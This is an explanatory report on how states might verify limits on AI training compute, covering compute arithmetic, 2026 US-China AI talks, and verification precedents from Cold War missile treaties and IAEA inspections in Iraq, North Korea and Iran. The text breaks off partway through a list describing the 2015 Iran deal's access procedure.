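# Verifying AI training compute between states, and what allied support adds to enforcement

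## What is training compute, and why would states want to check it?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Governments that wanted to limit the most advanced AI could set the limit as an amount of training compute, and each could then try to check that the others kept to it. No such agreement appears to be in force, but there are detailed proposals. There are also precedents in the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, both for inspecting a rival's sites and for a state raiding a suspected site on its own.

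A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. At the start of training, the parameters are random and the output is gibberish. The developer's software feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over trillions of words. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes arithmetic on the same sort of chip, so an inspector can't tell just by looking at busy machines whether they are training a model or running one.

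The unit of counting is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP is an amount, while FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six FLOP for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about

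6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 FLOP,

a one followed by 26 zeros. A laptop that managed a trillion operations a second would need some three million years. Developers get this down to months with AI chips, processors in which thousands of small arithmetic units work side by side, and with data centres, the buildings that hold such chips by the ten thousand and supply them with electricity, cooling and fast links to one another.

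### The size of a large run

Take 10^26 FLOP as the job and 90 days as the time available. The H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick for stocks of AI hardware, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in the number format usual for training, but in a real run it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Suppose it delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP, and

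10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000 chips.

If each chip needs 1.4 kW, including its share of cooling and networking, the site draws about 45 MW day and night for three months.

Those figures depend on the deadline. Spread over a full year, the same run would need only 8,000 chips and about 11 MW. A developer could therefore use a smaller cluster by training for longer, but it would finish nine months behind a rival that didn't.

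*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, ranks Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation. The site belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and has a capacity of about 946 MW, 21 times that of the 45 MW site in the example. At 1.4 kW a chip, it would power about 680,000 chips, which could finish the 10^26 FLOP run in a little over four days, or do about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the real capacity is probably higher, but an operator rarely gives a whole site to one job. It is harder to say how much compute the largest training runs use, because the leading developers mostly keep the number secret, which is a fair part of the reason anyone would want verification.

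### Why compute rather than data or algorithms?

States worried about dangerous AI can't yet rely on checking what each other's models can do, though that would be ideal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists who do not speak for the UN, explains that the techniques for examining a model's inner workings are too weak to verify them reliably to another party. Data and algorithms are no easier to police, because a training set fits on a stack of drives and can be copied perfectly, and a better algorithm may be a few pages long or in an engineer's head.

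Chips are different, and the Board's case for them starts from four properties of compute. It is necessary, because frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) need huge amounts of it, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It is detectable, because large clusters of chips occupy large buildings. It is excludable, meaning a supplier can sell a chip to one buyer and withhold it from another, which nobody can do with an idea once it is public. It is also quantifiable, in operations per second, memory or the number of connected machines, so an agreement can specify an amount. The Board adds that compute is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and few firms have enough of them to train a frontier model, so a verification system would need the consent of relatively few parties.

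The case is good, but some of these properties are firmer than others. Quantifiability and detectability follow more or less from physics, at least for a site of the size worked out above. Necessity is less firm because it describes the frontier at a given moment. If the doubling continued, a run the size of today's largest would use a sixteenth as much compute as the largest run in two years' time. Developers can also get the same ability from less arithmetic as training methods improve. A limit fixed at one number would gradually become a worse measure of the danger.

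Excludability is politically sensitive, as the Board acknowledges, because some countries already enforce export controls on key hardware. The United States restricts which Nvidia chips China may buy and has recently moved against Chinese firms that rent capacity in data centres abroad, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported. The Board also expects renting abroad to be one way developers try to evade checks based on the location of chips. States proposing a chip-tracking scheme would therefore be asking China to help build something that looks to China a lot like the controls it objects to.

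The Board thinks that parties can verify some things now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, how it divides that compute between training and inference, and where the chips are. Computer scientists have discussed one design that relies on the companies that rent out computing power. A developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the provider confirms that notice before giving the developer access to its machines. This might be enough within one country or among friendly states, but not between rivals, because a government can pressure its own cloud companies to confirm whatever it wants.

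Closing that gap means building the checks into the hardware, so that neither side has to trust the other's staff. The most optimistic experts think making this work between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. That range is too wide to be much use to a negotiator. The Board advises starting with self-reporting and tamper-resistant records while engineers develop the hardware checks.

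### The problem of mutual restraint

Two governments may both think a limit is in their interest and still need to check that the other is keeping to it. Suppose, for illustration, that each values the outcome at 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. What each government does then depends on the value it puts on racing while the other holds back.

Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, both sides racing at 1, and holding back alone at 0. It prefers mutual restraint to racing alone because it fears the technology and would rather nobody had it. If it believes the other side will comply with probability p, holding back is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better when p is above one half. The government's choice therefore depends almost entirely on its evidence about whether the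 other side will comply. Two governments that both sincerely prefer restraint can end up racing merely because neither can see what the other is doing, and good inspection could get them out of the race.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 4, because a lead would be decisive. Cheating is then the better choice even if the other side is certain to comply, and inspection helps only if detection has consequences. Suppose the other side responds to detected cheating by racing too, which leaves both at 1. If the chance of detection is d, cheating is worth 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d. This is less than the 3 from complying once d passes one third. If a sanction lowers the value of detected cheating to −2, d only has to pass one sixth. Harsher consequences can therefore make up for unreliable checks, up to a point, but they also make a false alarm more harmful, especially if the consequence is an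 armed raid.

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, while enforcement is the response to a breach. The two can overlap in AI hardware, since a chip that blocked forbidden jobs would do both. The UN Board lists detection, deterrence and confidence-building among the uses of verification. Confidence-building deserves more attention than it gets, because a state that is complying has its own reasons to want to prove it. That state will still hesitate if the proof exposes too much. The Board calls this a trade-off between transparency and security, and notes that even the location or capacity of a data centre could reveal other strategic secrets.

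Legality is also different from legitimacy, which in politics means that other governments and publics believe an action is rightful. Most of the world may see a lawful sanction as bullying, and an attack with no legal basis may win quiet approval. Allied support mostly affects legitimacy, and can't by itself make an unlawful attack lawful. But if allies have examined the accuser's evidence themselves and then backed its action despite some harm to their own interests, other countries have more reason to believe the accusation.

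### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China, the two states whose consent would matter most, have held talks on AI, but they have not publicly agreed to limit training compute or to let each other inspect their chips.

In September 2026, China and the United States discussed AI for the first time under their trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November, and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Washington described the November session as the inaugural one (Yeni Şafak,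 *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*), while Beijing called it the next round.

It is unclear whether that session took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave the date as 27 November and reported that preparations were under way through the trade channel. On 24 November, the caption to a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still listed the meeting for November. By early December, no report had emerged that it took place.

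Presidents Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, a change of tone for a president who had resisted AI regulation. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when anyone would negotiate them. In Shenzhen Trump had favoured safeguards on "at least a minimal basis", but when reporters asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*,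 from the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

The most specific result of the talks is an understanding about weapons. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi both wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. TechRadar pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi's reported words were broader. In the Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

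Neither Beijing nor Washington has said much about verification itself, so their views must be inferred from related positions. Beijing wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, as its Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated after the September summit. That position is compatible with an international inspectorate, though Guo did not propose one. Trump told the summit audience in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which is hard to reconcile with allowing foreign inspectors into American data centres. He also said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he follows through, more of the world's compute will be in the United States, where only Washington can admit inspectors.

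The incident channel may be the closest thing to a first step. In the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, wanted the November talks to settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it fails to, which would amount to a small compliance regime. Analysts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* were more cautious. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said that each government would first need a domestic system that obliges its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thought that the modest September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Even a working channel would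 carry only what each side chose to disclose, and a state that was secretly training a forbidden model would not report it.

Some people in the industry and in Congress want AI development to slow down. In an essay published on 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned of humanity losing control to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and urged researchers to leave their "default path". VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, responded by calling for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A pause enacted by Congress would bind only American laboratories. Opponents would object that China might continue in secret, and without verification the pause's supporters would have little answer.

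Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. In the days before, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described growing contact between the two militaries but slow progress on a memorandum to prevent accidents between them, even though they have had a consultative forum on maritime safety for years. An agreement on training compute would have to start with far less groundwork, and it would require access to machines that both governments regard as a source of national power.

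## How did the United States and Russia inspect each other's weapons?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Moscow would accept three inspections a year on its territory, and Washington wanted seven. The inspections were for underground tests, because a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. Other countries could detect tests in the atmosphere or the ocean from outside Soviet borders. The Harvard Crimson reported that American officials thought the Soviet Union could hide underground tests of less than five kilotons, and they wanted to visit some of the sites where instruments had recorded suspicious signals.

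Both sides had already changed their positions considerably. According to a chronology in Time, the Soviet Union offered three inspections in 1960, when the United States suggested twenty, and withdrew the offer in 1961. Nikita Khrushchev revived it in December 1962, partly because he mistakenly believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had hinted at two to four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that Dean had said eight to ten, already down from twelve to twenty. Dean had held the conversations without an interpreter, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American account.

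Kennedy and Khrushchev made some progress on equipment. Khrushchev offered sites for three unmanned seismic stations, and agreed to move two of them after Kennedy objected that they lay outside the main earthquake zones. But Khrushchev wrote that inspection was unnecessary in general, and that he was offering a few visits only to get an agreement. He often said that more than three visits would amount to spying.

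According to an article in War on the Rocks, the figures of three and seven visits were political judgments about how much doubt a government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist. Rough arithmetic supports this. Suppose instruments recorded 30 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a bomb. Inspectors choosing at random would have a 23% chance of finding it with seven visits and a 10% chance with three. Neither chance would reassure someone who expected cheating, but either might deter a government that feared exposure.

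In July 1963 Khrushchev ruled out even a single inspection. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, by Kimball and Boese, recounts that he compared American promises not to spy to a cat's promise to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. He had already said he would accept a narrower ban, on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, because it avoided the question of inspections. The negotiators finished that treaty in ten days. It banned tests that the two governments could detect from a distance, but not underground tests, which would have required inspectors on site. Kennedy won his generals' support by promising them extensive underground testing, which went on for three more decades.

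### The INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, and this time the Soviet Union accepted inspectors. The treaty gave each side three years to destroy all its ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and banned both sides from ever having such missiles again.

Each government first told the other what weapons it had. The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* reproduces these declarations. The entry for the Soviet base at Postavy, for example, lists nine SS-20 missiles, nine launchers and coordinates to the nearest second. The parties had to update these data every six months.

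Inspectors then checked the lists. In the first 90 days, teams of ten visited the declared sites, 133 in the Soviet Union and its allies' territory and 31 on the American side, and had 24 hours at each to count everything the treaty covered. They recorded 7,681 items, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and this count was the baseline for the verification that followed. They also confirmed the standard dimensions of the missiles so that later teams could recognize them.

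Other teams watched the destruction of the missiles. General Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspection agency, led the group that saw the first Soviet missile destroyed, at the Kapustin Yar test site. Lajoie wrote in *The INF Treaty* that his inspectors had complete access during their preliminary inspection. By the end of May 1991 the United States had eliminated 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. When a base closed, inspectors could visit within 60 days to confirm that missile work there had stopped. Each side could also make 20 short-notice visits a year to declared or formerly declared sites for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and ten a year for the five after that. The host had nine hours to get the inspectors to the site they had chosen.

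Missile factories were harder to inspect. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was now assembling the SS-25, a permitted longer-range missile with a stage that looked much like one of the SS-20's from the outside. So the United States permanently stationed up to 30 inspectors there (Federation of American Scientists, *INF Treaty Mission*). They watched the gate and patrolled the perimeter day and night, but they could not enter the plant. Soviet inspectors did the same at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

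The same two missiles caused trouble in the field, because a sealed SS-25 canister might have had an SS-20 inside. The negotiators found a way round this in the warheads. An SS-20 carried three and an SS-25 carried one, and nuclear warheads give off neutrons that pass through a canister wall. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* sets out the procedure:

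1. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured both types at Soviet bases, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. These became the benchmarks.
2. At a converted base, inspectors measured the neutrons outside each canister while the host watched, and both sides recorded the data.
3. If a reading was within 50% of the benchmark, the missile passed. If it differed by more, the host had to open the canister.
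4. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could choose one canister at random for the host to open.

A 50% margin was precise enough for this test, because three similar warheads would give off very roughly three times as many neutrons as one. Because of the random opening, even a host that could fool the detector risked being caught.

Inspectors could visit only listed sites. Lajoie said at the time that this was not an "anytime/anywhere" regime. The Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* argued that on-site inspection was oversold. It said Reagan had spent years claiming that earlier treaties were unverifiable, so his own needed inspectors for political reasons.

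For anything not on the lists, each side relied on national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites and other sensors. States had spied on each other from orbit for years, but Article XII now barred each party from interfering with the other's monitoring. It also barred concealment that impeded monitoring, unless the concealment was part of normal training or maintenance. For up to three years, a party could also ask the other to display long-range mobile missiles at a base the requesting party chose. The host then had six hours to open the shelter roofs and bring the missiles outside, where they had to stay in view until twelve hours after the request. Each side could make six such requests a year.

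Disputes went to the Special Verification Commission, which met 26 times in 13 years and mostly settled practical details. The State Department (2001) counts 851 inspections by the United States over the same period and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successor states. The Americans had four times as many sites to visit, so the gap is unsurprising.

The right to inspect expired in May 2001, but the ban had no end date. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance because it believed a new Russian missile had a banned range. Russia denied the charge and, as The Moscow Times (2018) reported, refused to let American inspectors look at the missile. The United States left the treaty the following year.

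### New START

The INF Treaty abolished a class of weapon, so a single missile found after 1991 would have proved a breach. Long-range nuclear weapons were harder to check because both sides meant to keep some. START, the 1991 treaty that first cut them, counted warheads by assigning a fixed number to each launcher. This method was easy to check but inaccurate. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the United States reported more than 5,900 deployed warheads under START's rules in July 2009, when the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200.

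New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its method of counting warheads came closer to the real number than START's had. Its checks were also cheaper and simpler, with two types of inspection instead of nine, and each check built on the one before.

Each side gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers, bombers and bases, with locations and technical details. Every missile and heavy bomber carried a unique identifier, like a serial number. When a missile was in a launcher, its number also appeared on or near the launcher, where inspectors could read it. When one of these items moved or changed status, its owner notified the other side. For example, the United States notified Russia whenever a heavy bomber spent more than 24 hours outside the country. The two sides exchanged 1,800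 such notifications in the first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Because the database was kept up to date, inspectors only had to check a sample of it. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One, at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could check the number of warheads as well as the missiles. The other eight were Type Two, at places such as storage sites that held only non-deployed systems. Inspectors could also use a neutron detector to check the host's declaration that an object was non-nuclear.

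How much could ten visits achieve? Suppose a country had 40 declared bases and gave false data about two of them. Ten visits to bases chosen at random would miss both with probability

(30/40) × (29/39) ≈ 0.56,

so inspectors would reach a false entry 44% of the time in one year and 69% of the time over two, if the lie stayed in place. A planner who wanted to keep a secret for a decade would not like those odds. For a missile at a base that nobody had declared, the chance was zero however many years passed, so the rules protecting satellites from interference and concealment remained in the new treaty. There was also a Bilateral Consultative Commission, where officials handled disputes and agreed each year on how many missile launches to exchange flight data for.

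The inspections went well for nine years. By February 2018 the two sides had carried out 252, according to the Arms Control Association. That is 36 a year over seven years, so on average both governments used their full quota. They also watched each other's pace. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, told reporters that if the Russians announced an inspection, the Americans would announce their own about a day later.

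In March 2020 the governments paused inspections because of COVID-19, and they never resumed them. In February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, the longest extension it allowed (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2020). The United States was ready to resume inspections in June 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. That August Russia refused an American inspection, complaining that its own inspectors did not have equal access, and in November it called off a meeting of the commission.

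Vladimir Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, this meant no inspections, no commission meetings and no data, though Russia promised to keep to the treaty's limits on weapons. In response, the United States withheld its own missile flight data (State Department, 2023). It then had to use its own satellites and other intelligence to judge whether Russia was keeping its promise. In January 2025, the State Department (2025) said it could not certify that Russia was complying with the treaty. New START expired in February 2026.

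Nothing in this history suggests that the inspection methods had stopped working. Russia stopped admitting inspectors while it was at war with Ukraine and the United States was arming Ukraine, and inspectors could not check serial numbers or use neutron detectors without Russia's consent.

### Which of these conditions do AI chips meet?

The missile inspections depended on the missiles being few, large and easy to count. Only large collections of AI chips meet that condition. The INF Treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles in all, while the 45 MW site in the earlier calculation would hold about 32,000 chips, each small enough to carry in a bag. The parties could give chips serial numbers and record them in a database, but a chip would be much easier to hide than a missile.

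The buildings are more promising. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists heat, cooling equipment and power use among the signs that could reveal a large data centre without its owner's consent. It also lists ways to hide these signs, such as building underground or pumping the heat into a lake. It suggests that commitments like those in START could protect satellite monitoring from interference. A ban on concealment would be at least as useful, because hiding a data centre's heat would then be a breach, whatever the chips inside were used for.

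Determining what AI chips are doing is harder than checking for SS-20 missiles was. Inspectors at converted Soviet bases had to tell one warhead from three, and they could detect an emission that passed through the missile canister. No comparable emission is known to distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one. War on the Rocks adds that one cluster may handle commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, which makes the trade-off between transparency and security even harder.

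Monitoring at factory gates has a closer parallel in AI verification. Wasil and colleagues propose inspecting chip plants to count what they produce, and inspectors would have few plants to watch because so much advanced production is at one company, TSMC. But Votkinsk and Magna were on the two parties' own soil, so each government could admit the other's inspectors in exchange for the same right. Most of the plants that matter for AI chips are in Taiwan, which would have to agree to the inspections and whose status Washington and Beijing dispute.

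Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and accepted this because both would end at zero. A single compute limit for everyone could work the same way. But nuclear rivals could tolerate equal limits because each could destroy the other even if it had slightly fewer missiles. A government that expects a lead in AI to be decisive and lasting has much less reason to accept an equal limit, as War on the Rocks acknowledges. An AI agreement would also have to satisfy more than two parties, because other countries host chips and cloud services, and private companies own most of the machines. The missiles belonged to armed forces, whose commanders could order sites opened to inspectors.

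Reciprocity is the easiest condition to copy. Two governments can agree on equal inspection quotas and match each other visit for visit, as Gottemoeller described. They can also match each other's refusals, as the United States and Russia did in 2023.

Timing may be the most awkward difference between inspecting missiles and inspecting AI training. A missile that inspectors missed one year would usually still exist the next, but a training run can finish in 90 days. If inspectors made ten random visits a year to 40 data centres, the chance that they would visit a particular site during such a run is about 6%. They would therefore have to check reliable records of what the chips had done since the last visit, which neither missile treaty required.

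## What have international inspectorates managed to find out?

The missile inspectors each worked for one of the two rivals. An AI agreement with more parties would probably need inspectors who answer to all of them, and two organisations have run inspections like that for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that countries aren't turning civilian nuclear material into bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks compliance with a ban on chemical weapons. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors.

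### How nuclear safeguards work

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, and the IAEA calls uranium highly enriched once it reaches 20%. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel. To use it in a bomb, a state must first separate it chemically from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing.

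Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to IAEA checks (safeguards) on all their peaceful nuclear material. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises, including the United States and China, let the agency check only selected facilities (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have therefore never accepted the full system that people often propose as a model for compute.

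Safeguards start with declarations. A state tells the agency how much nuclear material it has and where, and describes the design of each plant before any material arrives. Inspectors then compare the building with the declared design.

Inspectors also use material accountancy. They take the material a plant had at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what is there at the end. This is easy for fuel rods, which can be counted, but much harder for powders and liquids, because every measurement has an error. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its annual balance has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. If inspectors accept a false alarm one time in twenty, a loss has to reach about 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kg, before they have a 95% chance of noticing it. Calculating the balance more often helps, but accountancy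 alone can't protect a plant like that.

Operators can also cheat. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists methods such as borrowing material from another plant while inspectors visit, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and exaggerating the amount thrown away as waste.

Seals and cameras cover the time between inspectors' visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, though it can't prevent them from doing so. If the seal is intact, inspectors don't need to measure the contents again. Cameras record movements of fuel. Since the 1990s inspectors have also wiped surfaces with cotton cloths and sent them to laboratories, which can measure the isotopes in a single microscopic particle. If a plant declared for 4% enrichment has particles of uranium enriched to 60% on its walls, the operator will have to explain them.

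If all this leaves the agency unable to do its job, it can request a special inspection at a site the state has not declared. According to Fischer's history of the IAEA, the agency must first seek the state's agreement, but its Board of Governors can order the state to admit inspectors at once. If the state still refuses, the Board can report it to the UN Security Council.

### How much, and how soon?

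Inspectors can't account for every gram, so the IAEA plans around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium, which needs more work. These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing.

The quantities of nuclear material that inspectors treat as enough for a weapon may be too high. Fischer traces them to a UN study of the mid-1960s and reports that many people believe a moderately sophisticated country could now build a weapon with less. Lowering them would require more inspections everywhere and a larger budget.

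Timely detection means noticing a loss before the state can turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA's glossary puts this conversion time at seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, one to three weeks for pure compounds, one to three months for material in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These figures assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The agency inspects the most dangerous forms most often, but even if it raises the alarm promptly, other governments have only weeks to act.

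### Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT and let the IAEA inspect its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Its reactor fuel contained more than 25 kg of highly enriched uranium in total. But the fuel was split between two reactors, neither had a significant quantity, and the agency set the frequency of its visits separately for each reactor. Fischer thinks this explains why inspectors came only twice a year.

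Inspectors correctly found nothing wrong with the material Iraq had declared, but Iraq was trying to make bomb material in undeclared plants from undeclared uranium. Davis and Kay (1992) estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the effort employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and was worth $5–10 billion.

Iraq's secret uranium enrichment programme came to light only after it lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons work and admit inspectors. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) describes what followed. On 18 April Iraq replied that it had nothing to declare. Nine days later, after the IAEA asked it to clarify, it sent a list of materials and facilities. In late June Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of two sites, Abu Ghraib and Falluja, and removed equipment after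 the chief inspector told them not to. The inspectors photographed enough of the equipment to conclude that Iraq was enriching uranium with large electromagnets. On 7 July Iraq admitted that it had a substantial secret enrichment programme.

Inspectors had help knowing where to look. An Iraqi engineer who defected after the war had described the electromagnetic equipment, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. American analysts had discounted the electromagnetic method because it was slow and inefficient when the United States used it in the 1940s. The United States also told the IAEA which sites to visit. Governments had previously been reluctant to share such information because it could reveal their sources and what their satellites could detect.

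Some of the later tips were bad. By 1993, according to Hymans (2014), the UN commission working alongside the IAEA was sending its inspectors on "wild goose chases" based on very poor intelligence. By September 1994 the IAEA had made 634 visits to 151 sites, and when its inspectors left in December 1998, it said it had a coherent picture of the programme and had dismantled it. That judgment proved more accurate than the American claims before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had restarted the programme.

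In 1995, after the defection of Hussein Kamel, a senior official, Iraq admitted to a further plan to take the fuel from both inspected reactors and build a single bomb as fast as possible. The IAEA said that this would have been a "readily detectable" violation, and found that Iraq had not diverted any of the fuel. But with two visits a year, detection could have taken six months, while that kind of fuel can be converted for use in a bomb in one to three months. Four visits a year, which Fischer argues the total amount of fuel justified, would have cut the maximum delay to three months. Inspectors should not have had to rely on the possibility that Iraq would struggle to recover the uranium.

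Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told its Board in July 1991 that the agency could find secret work with a high degree of assurance if it had three things: information about suspicious sites, including intelligence from governments; an unquestioned right to visit those sites at short notice; and the Security Council's backing. The agency had all three in Iraq only because Iraq had lost a war.

The agency then sought more information and access in peacetime. Before 1991 it had mostly checked that states' declarations were correct. In 1993 it began reviewing how to check that they were also complete, which led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that signs a protocol based on this model has to report on uranium mines, nuclear research and exports of specialised equipment, and let inspectors visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice. Signing is voluntary, though, so a state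 planning to cheat can decline.

### North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one batch in 1990, far too little for a bomb. Chemical analysis of samples the IAEA took from the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon contradicted that declaration.

Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so a laboratory can work out when it took place by comparing the amounts of the two elements. About 5% of the plutonium-241 decays into americium in the first year, and about 13% within three years. The samples from North Korea indicated that it had separated plutonium in several batches over about three years, and the isotopes in the plutonium didn't match those in the waste. North Korea had evidently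 separated more plutonium than it declared, but the samples couldn't show whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

American satellites had photographed two undeclared sites nearby that looked like stores for reprocessing waste, and the waste might settle the question. Blix asked for a special inspection of both sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, saying they were unrelated military sites. After seeing the satellite pictures, the Board gave North Korea a month to comply. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

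The Board referred the case to the Security Council in April. In May the Council only called on North Korea to reconsider, and China abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, and a deal with the United States the next year froze its plutonium production but postponed the inspection. The inspectors never saw the sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

This is the IAEA's best piece of detective work. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, counts four prominent cases of illicit nuclear activity and credits the agency with detecting only this one. He adds that the agency appeared to be formally meeting its timeliness goals while all four countries were cheating. Those goals covered declared material, so the agency could meet them without noticing an undeclared plant.

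### The 2015 Iran deal

Iran's secret construction of an enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002, Ford writes in a paper for the Hudson Institute. In 2005 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement, and the Security Council later issued demands and imposed sanctions. In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from the sanctions. Carnegie Endowment (2015) called the agreement's implementation the most important test of multilateral nuclear verification in the coming years.

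Iran agreed to cap enrichment at 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. It also agreed to apply an Additional Protocol and let inspectors monitor its uranium mills and the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. An undeclared enrichment plant would then have needed its own undeclared supplies of uranium and centrifuges.

Negotiators had seen North Korea refuse an inspection and wait, so they gave disputes over access a deadline:

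1. The IAEA told Iran why it was worried about a site and asked for an explanation.
2. If the answer didn't satisfy it, the agency could ask to visit. The two then had 14 days to agree on access or some other way to settle the matter.
3. If they failed, a commission of the seven countries and the European Union had seven days to decide what Iran must do. Five of the eight votes were enough.
4. Iran had three days to do it.

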